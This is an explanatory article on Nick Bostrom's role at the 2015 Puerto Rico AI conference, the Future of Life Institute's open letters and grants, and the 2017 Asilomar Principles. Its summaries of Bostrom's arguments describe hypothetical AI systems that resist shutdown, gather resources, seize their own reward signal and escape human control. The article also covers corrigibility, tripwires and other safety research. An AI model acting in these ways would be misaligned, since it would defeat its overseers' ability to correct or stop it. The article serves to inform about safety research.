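# Nick Bostrom, the 2015 Puerto Rico AI conference and the Future of Life Institute's open letters

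## What was the Puerto Rico conference, and what did Bostrom say there?

Nick Bostrom (born 1973) is a Swedish philosopher known for his work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. He directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at the University of Oxford, from 2005 until it closed in 2024. His 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* brought his worries about advanced AI to a wide audience.

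In the first days of January 2015, Bostrom spoke at a private conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and three others had founded the year before, organised the conference. It brought together leading AI researchers and people who thought AI might lead to catastrophe, and it produced an open letter on research priorities that Bostrom signed.

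### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean any mind that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". He argues that if engineers build an AI about as capable as a person, it could help to build a better one, which could help to build a better one still, because designing AI is intellectual work. The statistician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Bostrom thinks it could happen quickly, partly because the brains of a dull person and a brilliant one are almost identical, so the gap between them may be trivial from an engineer's point of view. Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile, quotes him as saying that progress might raise no alarm until one step short of something radically superintelligent.

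Such a system would not necessarily have goals people like. Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and that most final goals make the same intermediate steps useful, such as staying switched on and gathering resources. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview by a charity evaluator whose staff went to San Juan, retells two of his hypothetical cases. In one, an AI with the goal of evaluating the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture unproved at the time, converts the solar system into computing hardware, including the atoms in the bodies of the people who wanted the answer. In the other, a factory AI with the goal of making paperclips converts the Earth, and then much of the observable universe, into paperclips. In both cases the harm comes from the bad goal the makers gave the AI, rather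 than from a misunderstanding of their instructions.

The control problem is how to ensure that a superintelligent system does what its makers intend. Bostrom worries about the order in which AI and the control problem will be solved, because he suspects the control problem will take longer. He opens the book with a fable about sparrows who look for an owl egg so they can raise a helper, and put off working out how to tame owls.

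Several steps in this argument could fail. GiveWell called it "highly speculative", though plausible enough to prepare for, and said it depends on the system being competent across a very wide range of domains and being an agent, something that picks actions by their predicted consequences. Narrower tools might arrive first and change the situation. The speed is also doubtful, since chess programs took decades to get from the level of a strong tournament player to beating everyone. Bostrom wrote in the book that many of its points were probably wrong. Most of the ideas were not new. Khatchadourian credits him with bringing the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy body of thought from the margins of academia, and Brundage (2015), reviewing the book for the journal *Futures*, judged it clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature.

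### The sceptical panel of 2008–09

AI researchers had looked at these ideas six years before San Juan and mostly put them aside. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened a panel on long-term AI futures, which he chaired with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants. After months of email and phone calls, they met in February 2009 at Asilomar, in California, where biologists had discussed the hazards of recombinant DNA in 1975.

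One of the panel's subgroups dealt with the pace of AI and fears about control. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup suggested outreach to explain how unlikely the radical outcomes were and to draw attention back to shorter-term problems. Still, the panellists agreed that research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be worthwhile, and some wanted a sharper definition of "intelligence explosion" so that people could study its likelihood. David McAllester, who led the long-term group, told Khatchadourian that it felt like hubris to claim 99 per cent certainty that the next fifty years would be safe. Selman remembered the general mood as "it's all academic".

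In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for the January 2015 conference in San Juan, Selman reported a change of sentiment among "a good fraction of AI researchers". His main explanation was that machine perception had begun to work after more than fifty years of effort. He also cited the success of deep learning (neural networks with far more data and computing power than in the 1980s) and commercial interest on a scale new to the field. He did not list Bostrom's book among his reasons. Selman said more researchers now thought human-level AI was approaching, but they had no consensus beyond that, including on what to do.

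### Four days in San Juan

The Future of Life Institute's first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", ran from the evening of Friday 2 January to lunchtime on Monday 5 January 2015. Its aim, according to the institute's notice *AI conference* (2015), was to find research directions that would maximise the benefits of AI "while avoiding pitfalls".

A fuller account, the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), lists an eleven-member scientific organising committee. It included the three founders of the AI company DeepMind (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman), both chairs of the AAAI panel, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the field's standard textbook. Bostrom was not a member. Tallinn, FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge provided money and organisational support. Ó hÉigeartaigh,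 who ran CSER at the time, names only Tallinn as the funder in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

The caption to the group photograph has 79 names. According to the participants' booklet, the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), the guests included machine-learning researchers such as Richard Sutton and Ilya Sutskever, as well as economists, philosophers and Google's general counsel. A group came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian organization that worked on the mathematics of safe superintelligence. Bostrom had at least four FHI colleagues with him. Five members of the AAAI panel also came, including Selman and Tom Dietterich, who was by then AAAI's president.

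FLI admitted no journalists. It also invoked the Chatham House rule, which normally lets people repeat what they heard at a meeting as long as they don't say who said it. FLI's stricter version prohibited sharing anyone's talk or statements without permission. Most speakers later posted their talks.

The programme had four themes: law, economics, the route to human-level AI, and its long-term consequences. The day before Bostrom spoke, Russell, a textbook author, presented Bostrom's ideas to the audience and treated concern about AI as respectable. In the overview session on Saturday morning, he quoted Good on the intelligence explosion and wrote in his slides that success in AI would be "the biggest event in human history". According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, the audience laughed loudly when Russell mentioned the notion that only Luddites who know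 little about AI worry about it.

Bostrom spoke in "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", a three-hour session late on Sunday afternoon. It covered the likely outcomes of an intelligence explosion, whether anyone could contain the resulting system, and what people could do in advance to improve the odds. The other speakers were Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla. Legg, the roboticist Murray Shanahan, the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI were on the panel. Talks in such sessions typically lasted 20 minutes, and the programme has no keynote.

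Tegmark later told Khatchadourian that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights, but that by the time of Bostrom's session "people were ready to listen to each other". Tegmark was recalling an event he had hosted, and he did not say that Bostrom had persuaded anyone.

### Bostrom's slides

Only the slides from Bostrom's talk survive. They show the order of his topics and some of his wording, but not how long he spent on each point, which points he qualified or skipped, or how the panel answered him.

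Bostrom opened *The Road Ahead* by asking when HLMI, which in his book means human-level machine intelligence, will arrive. His figures came from a poll he ran in 2012 and 2013 with the philosopher Vincent Müller. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) explain that the questionnaire used "high-level" because "human-level" provokes resistance. They defined HLMI as AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of it, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The median years come from Bostrom's slide, and the numbers of replies come from the published paper.

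| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and Theory of AI conference, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Artificial general intelligence conferences, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Combined | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

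The combined row is less reliable than it looks. Only 31 per cent replied, and two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. The largest group was people committed to building general AI. Sceptics may have stayed away. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to take part in what he called a "biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents again to check for this, but got only three more answers, too few to tell. Some respondents also gave much later dates than the medians suggest. The mean year for an even chance was 2081, and 28 people ticked "never" for the 90 per cent level. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, considers the most-cited authors the only sample free of the main faults of earlier surveys. That group's median year for an even chance was 2050, a decade later than the combined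 median. Müller and Bostrom said that they were gauging perceptions and had no well-founded predictions to offer.

One of the respondents was Selman. PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* has his signed remark that recent successes were "both exciting and somewhat concerning".

The AI researchers in San Juan also answered an informal poll. Their median year for an even chance of human-level AI was 2045, though some guessed hundreds of years or more, and the Future of Life Institute concluded only that the experts disagree and nobody knows. Sutton was himself very uncertain; Khatchadourian reports that he saw a 25 per cent chance by 2030 and a 10 per cent chance that it would never happen. These forecasts are now dated. In autumn 2023, respondents to the largest survey of AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years sooner than in a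 similar survey a year earlier. That survey, too, predates the advances of 2025 and 2026.

After the dates, Bostrom showed the takeoff diagram, which plots a system's capability over time. The curve climbs past a human baseline and a civilisation baseline (the combined ability of humanity) to "strong superintelligence". The diagram separates the time until takeoff from the duration of takeoff, which people easily confuse. Human-level AI could take a century to arrive and then become superintelligent within hours. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, intermediate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries.

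The curve also has a "crossover", the point after which the system's own work contributes more to its improvement than everyone else's does. In the book Bostrom puts the idea as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve the system further. Past the crossover, optimisation power grows with the system's own ability, so growth is exponential if recalcitrance stays constant. But growth can stay slow if each improvement makes the next one much harder. Much of the dispute about an intelligence explosion is over which of these is closer to the truth.

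Müller and Bostrom had also asked their experts about the speed of takeoff, but the answers are not in the slides. Given human-level AI, the median respondent saw a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence within two years and a 75 per cent chance within thirty. For the most-cited authors, the figures were 5 and 50 per cent. Two years already falls in Bostrom's intermediate range, so the respondents gave a fast takeoff very little chance. Bostrom himself was cautious in San Juan, saying that takeoff "might be rather fast".

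That phrase comes from a slide summing up the book. Superintelligence could be extremely powerful, and the result could be either a "singleton", a world with one decision-making agency at the top, or a "multipolar" world with many competing powers. In both cases, Bostrom wrote, things could easily go wrong, and in ways that are not obvious. He then listed some:

- Wire-heading: a system seizes control of its own reward signal instead of doing the task that the reward was for.
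- Mind crime: a system runs simulations so detailed that the simulated minds can suffer.
- Agentic behaviour that emerges in powerful optimisation processes. Bostrom's example to Khatchadourian was a question-answering machine that impounds a DeLorean in order to find out whether the car can travel through time.
- Convergent instrumental reasons, the point about resources and self-preservation above.
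- Simulations and blackmail, which the slide leaves unexplained.

People disagree about what belongs on this list. GiveWell mentions something very like wire-heading as a reason for hope, because a machine that has set its own reward to the maximum might leave the rest of the world alone.

The next slides listed a series of steps. Step 1 is to recognise that a problem exists, and step 2 is to recognise that it is non-trivial. Step 3 is to "care sufficiently about what happens", to which the slides then added "to humanity's cosmic endowment". The endowment is everything in the reachable universe that a surviving civilisation could one day use, and it is why Bostrom gives enormous weight to even small reductions in extinction risk. After these steps, the audience was to "develop and implement some wise course of action".

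For that course of action he had six items under the heading "What needs to be done":

- make theoretical progress on the control problem;
- get AI developers and the AI safety community to work together, so that they understand and trust each other;
- create safety experts whom companies can hire;
- spread enough awareness of the risk that serious projects want to hire them;
- keep the field orderly enough for people to tell good work from bad;
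- promote a sense of ethical responsibility, and look for trades that benefit all sides.

Only the first of the six is a research problem. The others are about building a profession and getting along with the people who develop AI, many of whom were in the audience. None of the six is a proposal for a law or a slowdown.

Bostrom gave the "common good principle" its own slide. He wrote that people should develop superintelligence only for everyone's benefit and "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals". He added that this is consistent with commercial rewards along the way, a reassurance that would have mattered to the companies present. FLI's Asilomar Principles included a slightly reworded version of the principle two years later.

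Bostrom then divided the work into tracks. The AI track ran from "philosophy" (his quotation marks), mathematics and theoretical computer science to implementation. He added a strategy track, which included policy and project management, and further tracks for other technologies such as cognitive enhancement.

Bostrom's "lines of attack" on the technical problem began with fifteen topics from MIRI's research agenda, most of them in logic and decision theory. One was corrigibility, the property of a system that lets its operators correct it or shut it down. FHI's own ideas included tripwires, which shut a system down when it shows signs of danger, and oracles, which only answer questions. He took inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do, from Russell. He also included approval-directed agents, which choose the actions their overseer would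 rate most highly, an idea from Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley. Bostrom was working from the theory of ideal agents, and his list did not mention neural networks, though Selman's slides for the same session gave deep learning as one reason for the field's change of mood.

Bostrom's last slide listed "research infrastructure needs" for the next two years but gave no dollar amounts. It included FHI, MIRI, CSER and FLI, possible new groups at Berkeley and at MIT or Harvard, industry (DeepMind and a start-up called Vicarious), and the Center for Applied Rationality, to find talent. Bostrom listed his own institute, FHI, first, and the audience included Tallinn, who already supported it. GiveWell put the annual budgets of FHI and MIRI at about $1 million each. Later that month Musk pledged $10 million to FLI for research grants.

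## What did the 2015 open letter commit Bostrom and the other signers to?

The four-paragraph open letter that Bostrom signed in January 2015 did not commit its signers to any action. They stated some beliefs about AI and recommended more research of a certain kind, with examples in a longer attached document.

### The letter's claims

In the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the signers write that for about twenty years AI researchers have concentrated on agents, systems that perceive their surroundings and act in them. This work has brought successes in areas such as speech recognition, machine translation and self-driving vehicles. They add that once a technology like this leaves the laboratory, even small improvements are worth a lot of money, which attracts investment in further improvements. They see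 "a broad consensus" that AI is progressing steadily and that its impact on society will probably grow.

In this economic feedback loop, people with money pay other people to improve AI. The letter contains nothing about the intelligence explosion that Bostrom describes, in which AI improves AI.

The signers argue that everything civilisation has to offer comes from human intelligence, so tools that magnify it could bring huge benefits, perhaps including an end to disease and poverty. They therefore recommend more research to make AI "robust and beneficial", by which they mean that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." That is close to Bostrom's control problem, but it applies to any AI system, including a self-driving car. They cite as a forerunner the AAAI panel of 2008–09, most of whose members had doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen.

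The words "superintelligence" and "extinction" do not appear in the letter. The only hint that anything could go wrong is the phrase "potential pitfalls", and the signers do not name any. They also do not ask for a law, a slowdown or any limit on what people may build. Someone who thought human-level AI was centuries away could sign without contradicting that view. Bostrom could sign too, as he had not proposed any limits in his San Juan slides either. His signature shows that he supported the research, but we cannot infer from the other signatures that those people accepted the argument of *Superintelligence*.

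FLI used much starker language in its call for grant proposals, issued the same month, than in the open letter that thousands signed. In the call, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), FLI wrote that AI might replace humans "perhaps altogether", and that creating human-level or superhuman AI could be both the biggest and the last event in human history. Yet it told applicants in its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) that the open letter summarised its position well.

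### The research priorities document

Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a research fellow at Bostrom's FHI, drafted the document attached to the letter. An early version, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark 2015), is dated 23 January. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark 2016) is a light revision that adds a protest against people who had called the agenda "anti-AI". It also describes the signatures as support for the document's priorities. That goes a little beyond the letter, which offers the document only as a set of examples.

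The short-term part covers economics, law and ethics, and computer science. Under economics, Russell and his co-authors ask which jobs machines will take first and whether a measure like GDP would still be useful in a heavily automated economy. Under law, they point out that if self-driving cars halved the 40,000 annual road deaths in the US, the makers might face 20,000 lawsuits rather than thanks for the lives saved. They also ask whether a ban on autonomous weapons would be enforceable, but they don't call for one.

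The computer science research has four headings, which appear again in the long-term research. The last column shows how many passages in the January version cite Bostrom.

| Heading | Question | Short-term example | Long-term example | Bostrom cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | Proving that a car's software meets its formal requirements | Proving the same of a system that rewrites itself | 0 |
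| Validity | Did I build the right system? | Choosing requirements that have no unwanted results | Getting a system to learn human values | 2 |
| Security | Can outsiders manipulate it? | Removing bugs that attackers exploit | Containing a system that might itself do harm | 1 |
| Control | If I built it wrong, can I fix it? | Handing control of a car back to the driver | Building a system that does not resist shutdown | 5 |

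Verification and validity are easy to confuse. A verification proof has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A system with a correct proof can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or ψ was the wrong requirement. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", the document attached to the letter, illustrates a bad ψ with a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which empties its container on the floor and cleans up the same dirt again and again. Bostrom's paperclip factory goes wrong in the same way. Nobody can rule out this kind of mistake with a proof, because there is no formal definition of "beneficial" to check ψ against.

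Self-improving systems make verification harder too. A system might try to prove that its successor is safe before building it. But by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system of sufficient power cannot, in the obvious way, establish that another system with similar reasoning is reliable. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" leaves open whether this problem can be overcome.

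Russell and colleagues justify the long-term part by arguing that a non-negligible chance of success in building highly capable AI is enough to warrant a modest investment in safety, just as a small chance of fire justifies insuring a house. Some researchers want to build systems that learn as broadly as people do and outperform them at most cognitive tasks. Opinions differ on whether they will succeed, but few would say with great confidence that the chance is negligible. To warn against overconfidence, Russell and colleagues cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

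The insurance argument rests on much weaker assumptions than Bostrom's appeal to humanity's cosmic endowment, because it works even for someone who cares only about ordinary losses. It does assume that research done now would help with systems whose design nobody yet knows. The Rutherford example is also selective, since confident forecasts of imminent breakthroughs have failed too.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* cites Bostrom only in its long-term part, where it draws on either *Superintelligence* or his 2012 paper on the intermediate steps that most goals make useful. The validity section cites the book on systems that seize their own reward signals and on ways of specifying goals indirectly. The security section takes from it the idea of designing an AI and its container together. The control section cites Bostrom in five passages, which cover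 the general difficulty of keeping control of very capable systems, the tendency to avoid shutdown, the tendency to gather resources, "domestic" goals of limited scope, and forecasts of superintelligence. The paper is more tentative than Bostrom on some of these points. For instance, it says "it has been argued" that systems would seek resources, and it calls for research on when that would be true.

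"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" discusses the intelligence explosion at the very end of its control section and takes no position on whether it will happen. It quotes the AAAI panel, which was sceptical and wanted a better definition. Its closest reference to extinction is a quotation from Eric Horvitz, the panel's co-chair, whose plan for a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford asked whether superintelligences could one day escape human control and threaten humanity. The document suggests that new research could "extend or critique" the work of groups such as MIRI.

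### Who signed

More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers, including Bostrom, had signed the letter by 11 January 2015, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The centre published the full text that day, so the letter cannot have been issued on 28 October 2015, the date on FLI's page. AAAI's *AI Magazine* reprinted it that winter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), with an editor's note giving the number of signers as nearly 7,000. The counter on FLI's page now shows 11,251, although the text below it still gives "over 8,000".

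These totals are a poor measure of opinion among AI researchers, because the signers also included artists, filmmakers, futurists and health workers. The first hundred or so names are more informative and include the president of AAAI, the three founders of DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known figures in deep learning. Some prominent signers, such as Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, openly rejected Bostrom's fears.

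Bostrom is 45th on the list, between the philosopher Huw Price and Stephen Hawking, and is identified as an Oxford professor of philosophy and director of FHI. The list runs from AI researchers to entrepreneurs and investors and then to scholars from other fields, so it is hard to believe that all of it is in order of signing, although the magazine's editor wrote that it was.

### Musk's money and Bostrom's centre

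Elon Musk announced his $10 million donation for research grants on 15 January. FLI's press release, reproduced in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". The letter can't have been his only reason, since he had already promoted *Superintelligence* on Twitter and spoken in San Juan.

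The Future of Life Institute (FLI) offered about $6 million in the first round. It gave priority to research that would keep AI beneficial even if it became far more capable, but work on near-term problems qualified if it was a likely first step toward that goal. FLI's *AI grant results* (2015) reports about 300 applications requesting a total of about $100 million. FLI invited roughly the best quarter to submit full proposals. FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* reports that it chose 37 teams in July to share about $7 million. The winners included the presidents of AAAI and of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's main conferences.

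Bostrom received the only grant for a research centre. It was worth $1.5 million, the top of the range FLI had advertised and about a fifth of the money. The Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, a joint project of FHI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, was to develop policies for governments and industry. According to its abstract, in CSER's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015), the centre would study AI systems "as they come to exceed human capabilities in most domains of interest", which is nearly Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. The open letter never mentions superintelligence, but it helped to fund the centre. Bostrom said, in the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence*, that the grant would let Oxford build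 the largest group of its kind in the world.

Several people involved in the grants had ties to the winners. Khatchadourian reports that FHI was helping to evaluate the proposals while its own was under consideration. Jaan Tallinn had co-founded both FLI, which gave the money, and CSER, which shared in the award. Russell and the IJCAI president, Francesca Rossi, both sat on FLI's scientific advisory board and won grants.

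FLI's safeguards were confidential review by outside experts, a ranking by a panel of scientists, and a limit of one full proposal for each closely associated group of applicants. Neither its call for proposals nor its answers to applicants' questions include a rule for reviewers with ties to an applicant. FLI also kept its outside reviewers' names secret, which is normal in science but makes it harder to check for conflicts of interest.

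The fullest account of the process is in Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving, added $1,186,000 to the round and sent staff to the final panel meeting. It thought the panel had judged proposals on their quality, without unduly favouring either mainstream academics or the existing safety community. But it also disclosed its own ties to the competition. Dewey, who was "highly involved in administering" it, was a friend and former colleague of one of Open Philanthropy's analysts, Nick Beckstead, himself an FHI research associate. Five applicants also had present or past links to FHI. None of this shows that anyone from FHI scored Bostrom's proposal, or that the proposal was weak, but it does mean that outsiders have to take the fairness of the award largely on trust.

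In a later review, Open Philanthropy was lukewarm about the six policy and strategy projects in the grant round. It thought some would probably have gone ahead anyway, and that it would not have funded them directly, though it had not studied them in depth. It also said the letter was part of the reason an official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell, who then argued for language similar to the letter's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals.

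### Weapons, and Bostrom's worry about the near term

FLI helped organise a second open letter that summer, which, unlike the first, asked for a limit. Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, presented it at the IJCAI conference in Buenos Aires. The *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) calls for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The signers argue that such weapons need no rare materials, so once a major power develops them they will become cheap and spread to terrorists and dictators. In *Open letter on AI weapons*, Tegmark (2015) counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other signers at the launch.

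It is unclear whether Bostrom signed. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) names Tallinn, Price, Hawking, Musk and Russell but not him. His absence is weak evidence that he didn't sign, because all five were founders or advisers of the Cambridge centre.

Most of the AI researchers who had begun to think about ethics focused on immediate problems such as weapons, privacy, unemployment and driverless cars. When Khatchadourian asked Bostrom about this new interest, Bostrom was dismayed and feared it would "swallow up the concerns for the longer term". But he added that it might be useful "to build bridges to these different communities" and to make his own issue part of a larger range of things to work on.

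The priorities document is an attempt at such a bridge. Someone who knows how to verify a car's software can find the problem of verifying a machine that rewrites itself under the same heading. But Bostrom's fear had some basis. FLI warned applicants that it would reject existing research relabeled as safety work, and a year and a half into the grants, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had become more concerned about this relabeling.

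One of the 37 winning projects, led by Owen Cotton-Barratt, set out to model the choice between near-term and long-term work. His summary gives arguments for both. Superintelligent systems are probably many years away and unlikely to share the architectures of 2015, which is a reason to build up long-term research. But people are better at answering near-term questions. More researchers can also join the long-term work later, whereas near-term work can only be done now.

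## What of Bostrom's is in the Asilomar Principles, and did he back FLI's later letters?

The 2015 open letter does not mention superintelligence or existential risk, but the 23 Asilomar AI Principles include both. FLI drew up the principles two years later at a meeting at Asilomar, where the sceptical AAAI panel had also met.

### How FLI made the principles

The conference ran from the evening of 5 January 2017 to lunchtime on 8 January, after a two-day workshop for the winners of FLI's grants. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists more than 150 people, about twice as many as in the San Juan photograph. They included Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, and Larry Page of Google. Bostrom was again not on the scientific organising committee.

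Before the Asilomar meeting, FLI read existing reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI, compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage the technology, and looked for overlaps. It then surveyed the people who were coming and revised the list using their suggestions. At the meeting, small groups discussed the draft, added new principles and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. FLI then asked all the participants which versions they supported. FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) reports that each of the 23 final principles had the support of at least 90 per cent of participants.

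Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who signed the principles, told the Future of Life Institute that it had done "something like a meta-analysis" of earlier proposals, which is a fair description of the first stage. The 90 per cent threshold let a small minority block anything specific, which favoured general wording. The voters were FLI's own guests, so the result shows what that group could agree on, not what AI researchers in general thought.

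Anyone could sign the principles afterwards. The signature counter on the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) shows 5,720, although the text below it still gives 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others. The page is dated 11 August 2017, which must be wrong, because the institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) already reported thousands of signatures on 2 February.

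Bostrom reportedly endorsed the principles, but his signature is unconfirmed. The conference records show that he attended and spoke, but not how he voted. Because the threshold was 90 per cent, a participant could have opposed any of the principles without stopping it.

### Bostrom's talk on control and governance

Bostrom spoke on Saturday 7 January, in a session called "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?" The corresponding session in San Juan had been about whether the intelligence explosion was science or fiction. In his slides, *Interactions Between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem* (Bostrom, 2017), he took up FLI's question of what is likely to happen next if someone develops human-level AI.

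He discussed it using the example of the Go champion Lee Sedol, who lost a match to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in March 2016. In October 2015 Lee expected to win "by a near landslide", but by 12 March he was saying "I kind of felt powerless". Bostrom's answer to FLI's question was one word, "superintelligence". The example shows how badly an expert can misjudge a machine's progress, but Go is one game with fixed rules, so it doesn't show that general AI would improve as fast.

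Bostrom then named three things to solve: intelligence, "scalable control" (control that keeps working as systems become more capable) and the governance problem. His list of technical topics still included corrigibility and inverse reinforcement learning, but since San Juan he had added adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a system, and interpretability, the study of how a system reaches its outputs. Both additions were active subjects in mainstream machine learning.

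Most of the talk was about openness, meaning how much AI developers should share. Bostrom observed that openness shrinks the gap between the leading developer and the nearest follower. He suggested that the gap might be a couple of years if developers share little, a few months if they share a lot, and zero if they share everything. A smaller gap has the advantage of making it harder for a small group to keep all the benefits.

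It also has a cost. Suppose the leader finishes building an advanced AI but needs another six months to make it safe. With a two-year lead, the leader can do the work and still be first. With a three-month lead, a rival who skips the work overtakes. Bostrom gave three conditions and wrote "doom" beside them:

- safety takes significant extra work after the AI is complete;
- a safe system at first performs significantly worse than an unsafe one;
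- the "vulnerable world hypothesis" is true once advanced AI exists.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that some level of technology would let any small group of reasonably competent people with access to it destroy the world, whatever everyone else did afterwards. Bostrom tentatively suggested biotechnology and nanotechnology as examples. If the hypothesis is true, sharing everything gives everyone that power at once.

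On this argument, a lead may be necessary, but it is not enough. The leader might spend the extra time getting further ahead, and a long lead brings back the danger of monopoly. Bostrom tried to deal with both problems in his recommendations. He favoured openness "for now", while developers prepared for a more collaborative approach later. Leading groups that trusted one another would coordinate or pool their research. They would be able to hold back science and algorithms until it was safe to share them, and would make a credible commitment to share the benefits and the influence. He did not explain in the slides who would decide which groups to trust, or what would make the commitment credible.

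After the talks, Bostrom joined Musk, Hassabis, Russell and five others on a panel that Tegmark moderated. The Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight* has a rough transcript of some of the remarks. In it, Bostrom says the speed of AI progress is hard to change because "there are big forces pushing on it". He thinks it more promising to ensure whoever gets there first has enough of a lead to "slow down for a few months" during the transition. Hassabis also wanted time at the end, and suggested the leading developers might agree to spend three years verifying their systems.

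Musk was more worried about concentrated power. Big Think reports that he thought the future would be good if anyone who wanted AI's powers could have them and people had a much faster connection between their brains and computers. Under the vulnerable world hypothesis, giving everyone those powers would be fatal. Musk and Bostrom had both warned about superintelligence for years, but they gave opposite advice on this question.

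### The common good principle

The last Asilomar Principle, number 23, is Bostrom's common good principle with a few changes. He worded his own version identically in *Superintelligence* and in his 2015 slides.

| | Bostrom, 2014 and 2015 | Asilomar, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "Superintelligence should be developed only" | "Superintelligence should only be developed" |
| Who benefits | "for the benefit of all of humanity" | "for the benefit of all humanity" |
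| Which values | "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" | the same words |
| Order | benefit, then values | values, then benefit |
| Addition | none | "rather than one state or organization" |

In the book, Bostrom discusses the principle as part of international collaboration. He wanted collaboration to start early, while nobody knew who stood to gain most from superintelligence, because that ignorance would make it easier to agree to share. But few governments would join a major project they did not yet consider important. In the meantime, people could promote a shared principle.

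The words added at Asilomar identify governments and companies as the likely offenders. The principle still allows a single state or company to build superintelligence if it does so for everyone's benefit, so it is compatible with Bostrom's wish for a leading developer with time to spare. It omits the reassurance in his slides that developers could still earn commercial rewards along the way.

Neither version has a test for which ideals are "widely shared", or a penalty for ignoring them. In 2020, researchers at Bostrom's own institute, FHI, tried to make the idea more concrete in a report on the "windfall clause", a promise by an AI company to give away part of any enormous profits. According to the University of Oxford's *AI*, a case study of Bostrom's influence prepared for an assessment of British universities, the report extends an economic concept from *Superintelligence*. The case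 study does not mention the Asilomar Principles, even though one of them is almost word for word Bostrom's.

It is unclear who proposed the principle for FLI's list. Bostrom may have proposed it himself, or FLI may have taken it from his book or slides when it collected existing proposals.

### Four more principles on the long term

Principles 19 to 22 also cover topics that Bostrom, among others, had written about. Each is worded more weakly than Bostrom's own writing on the topic.

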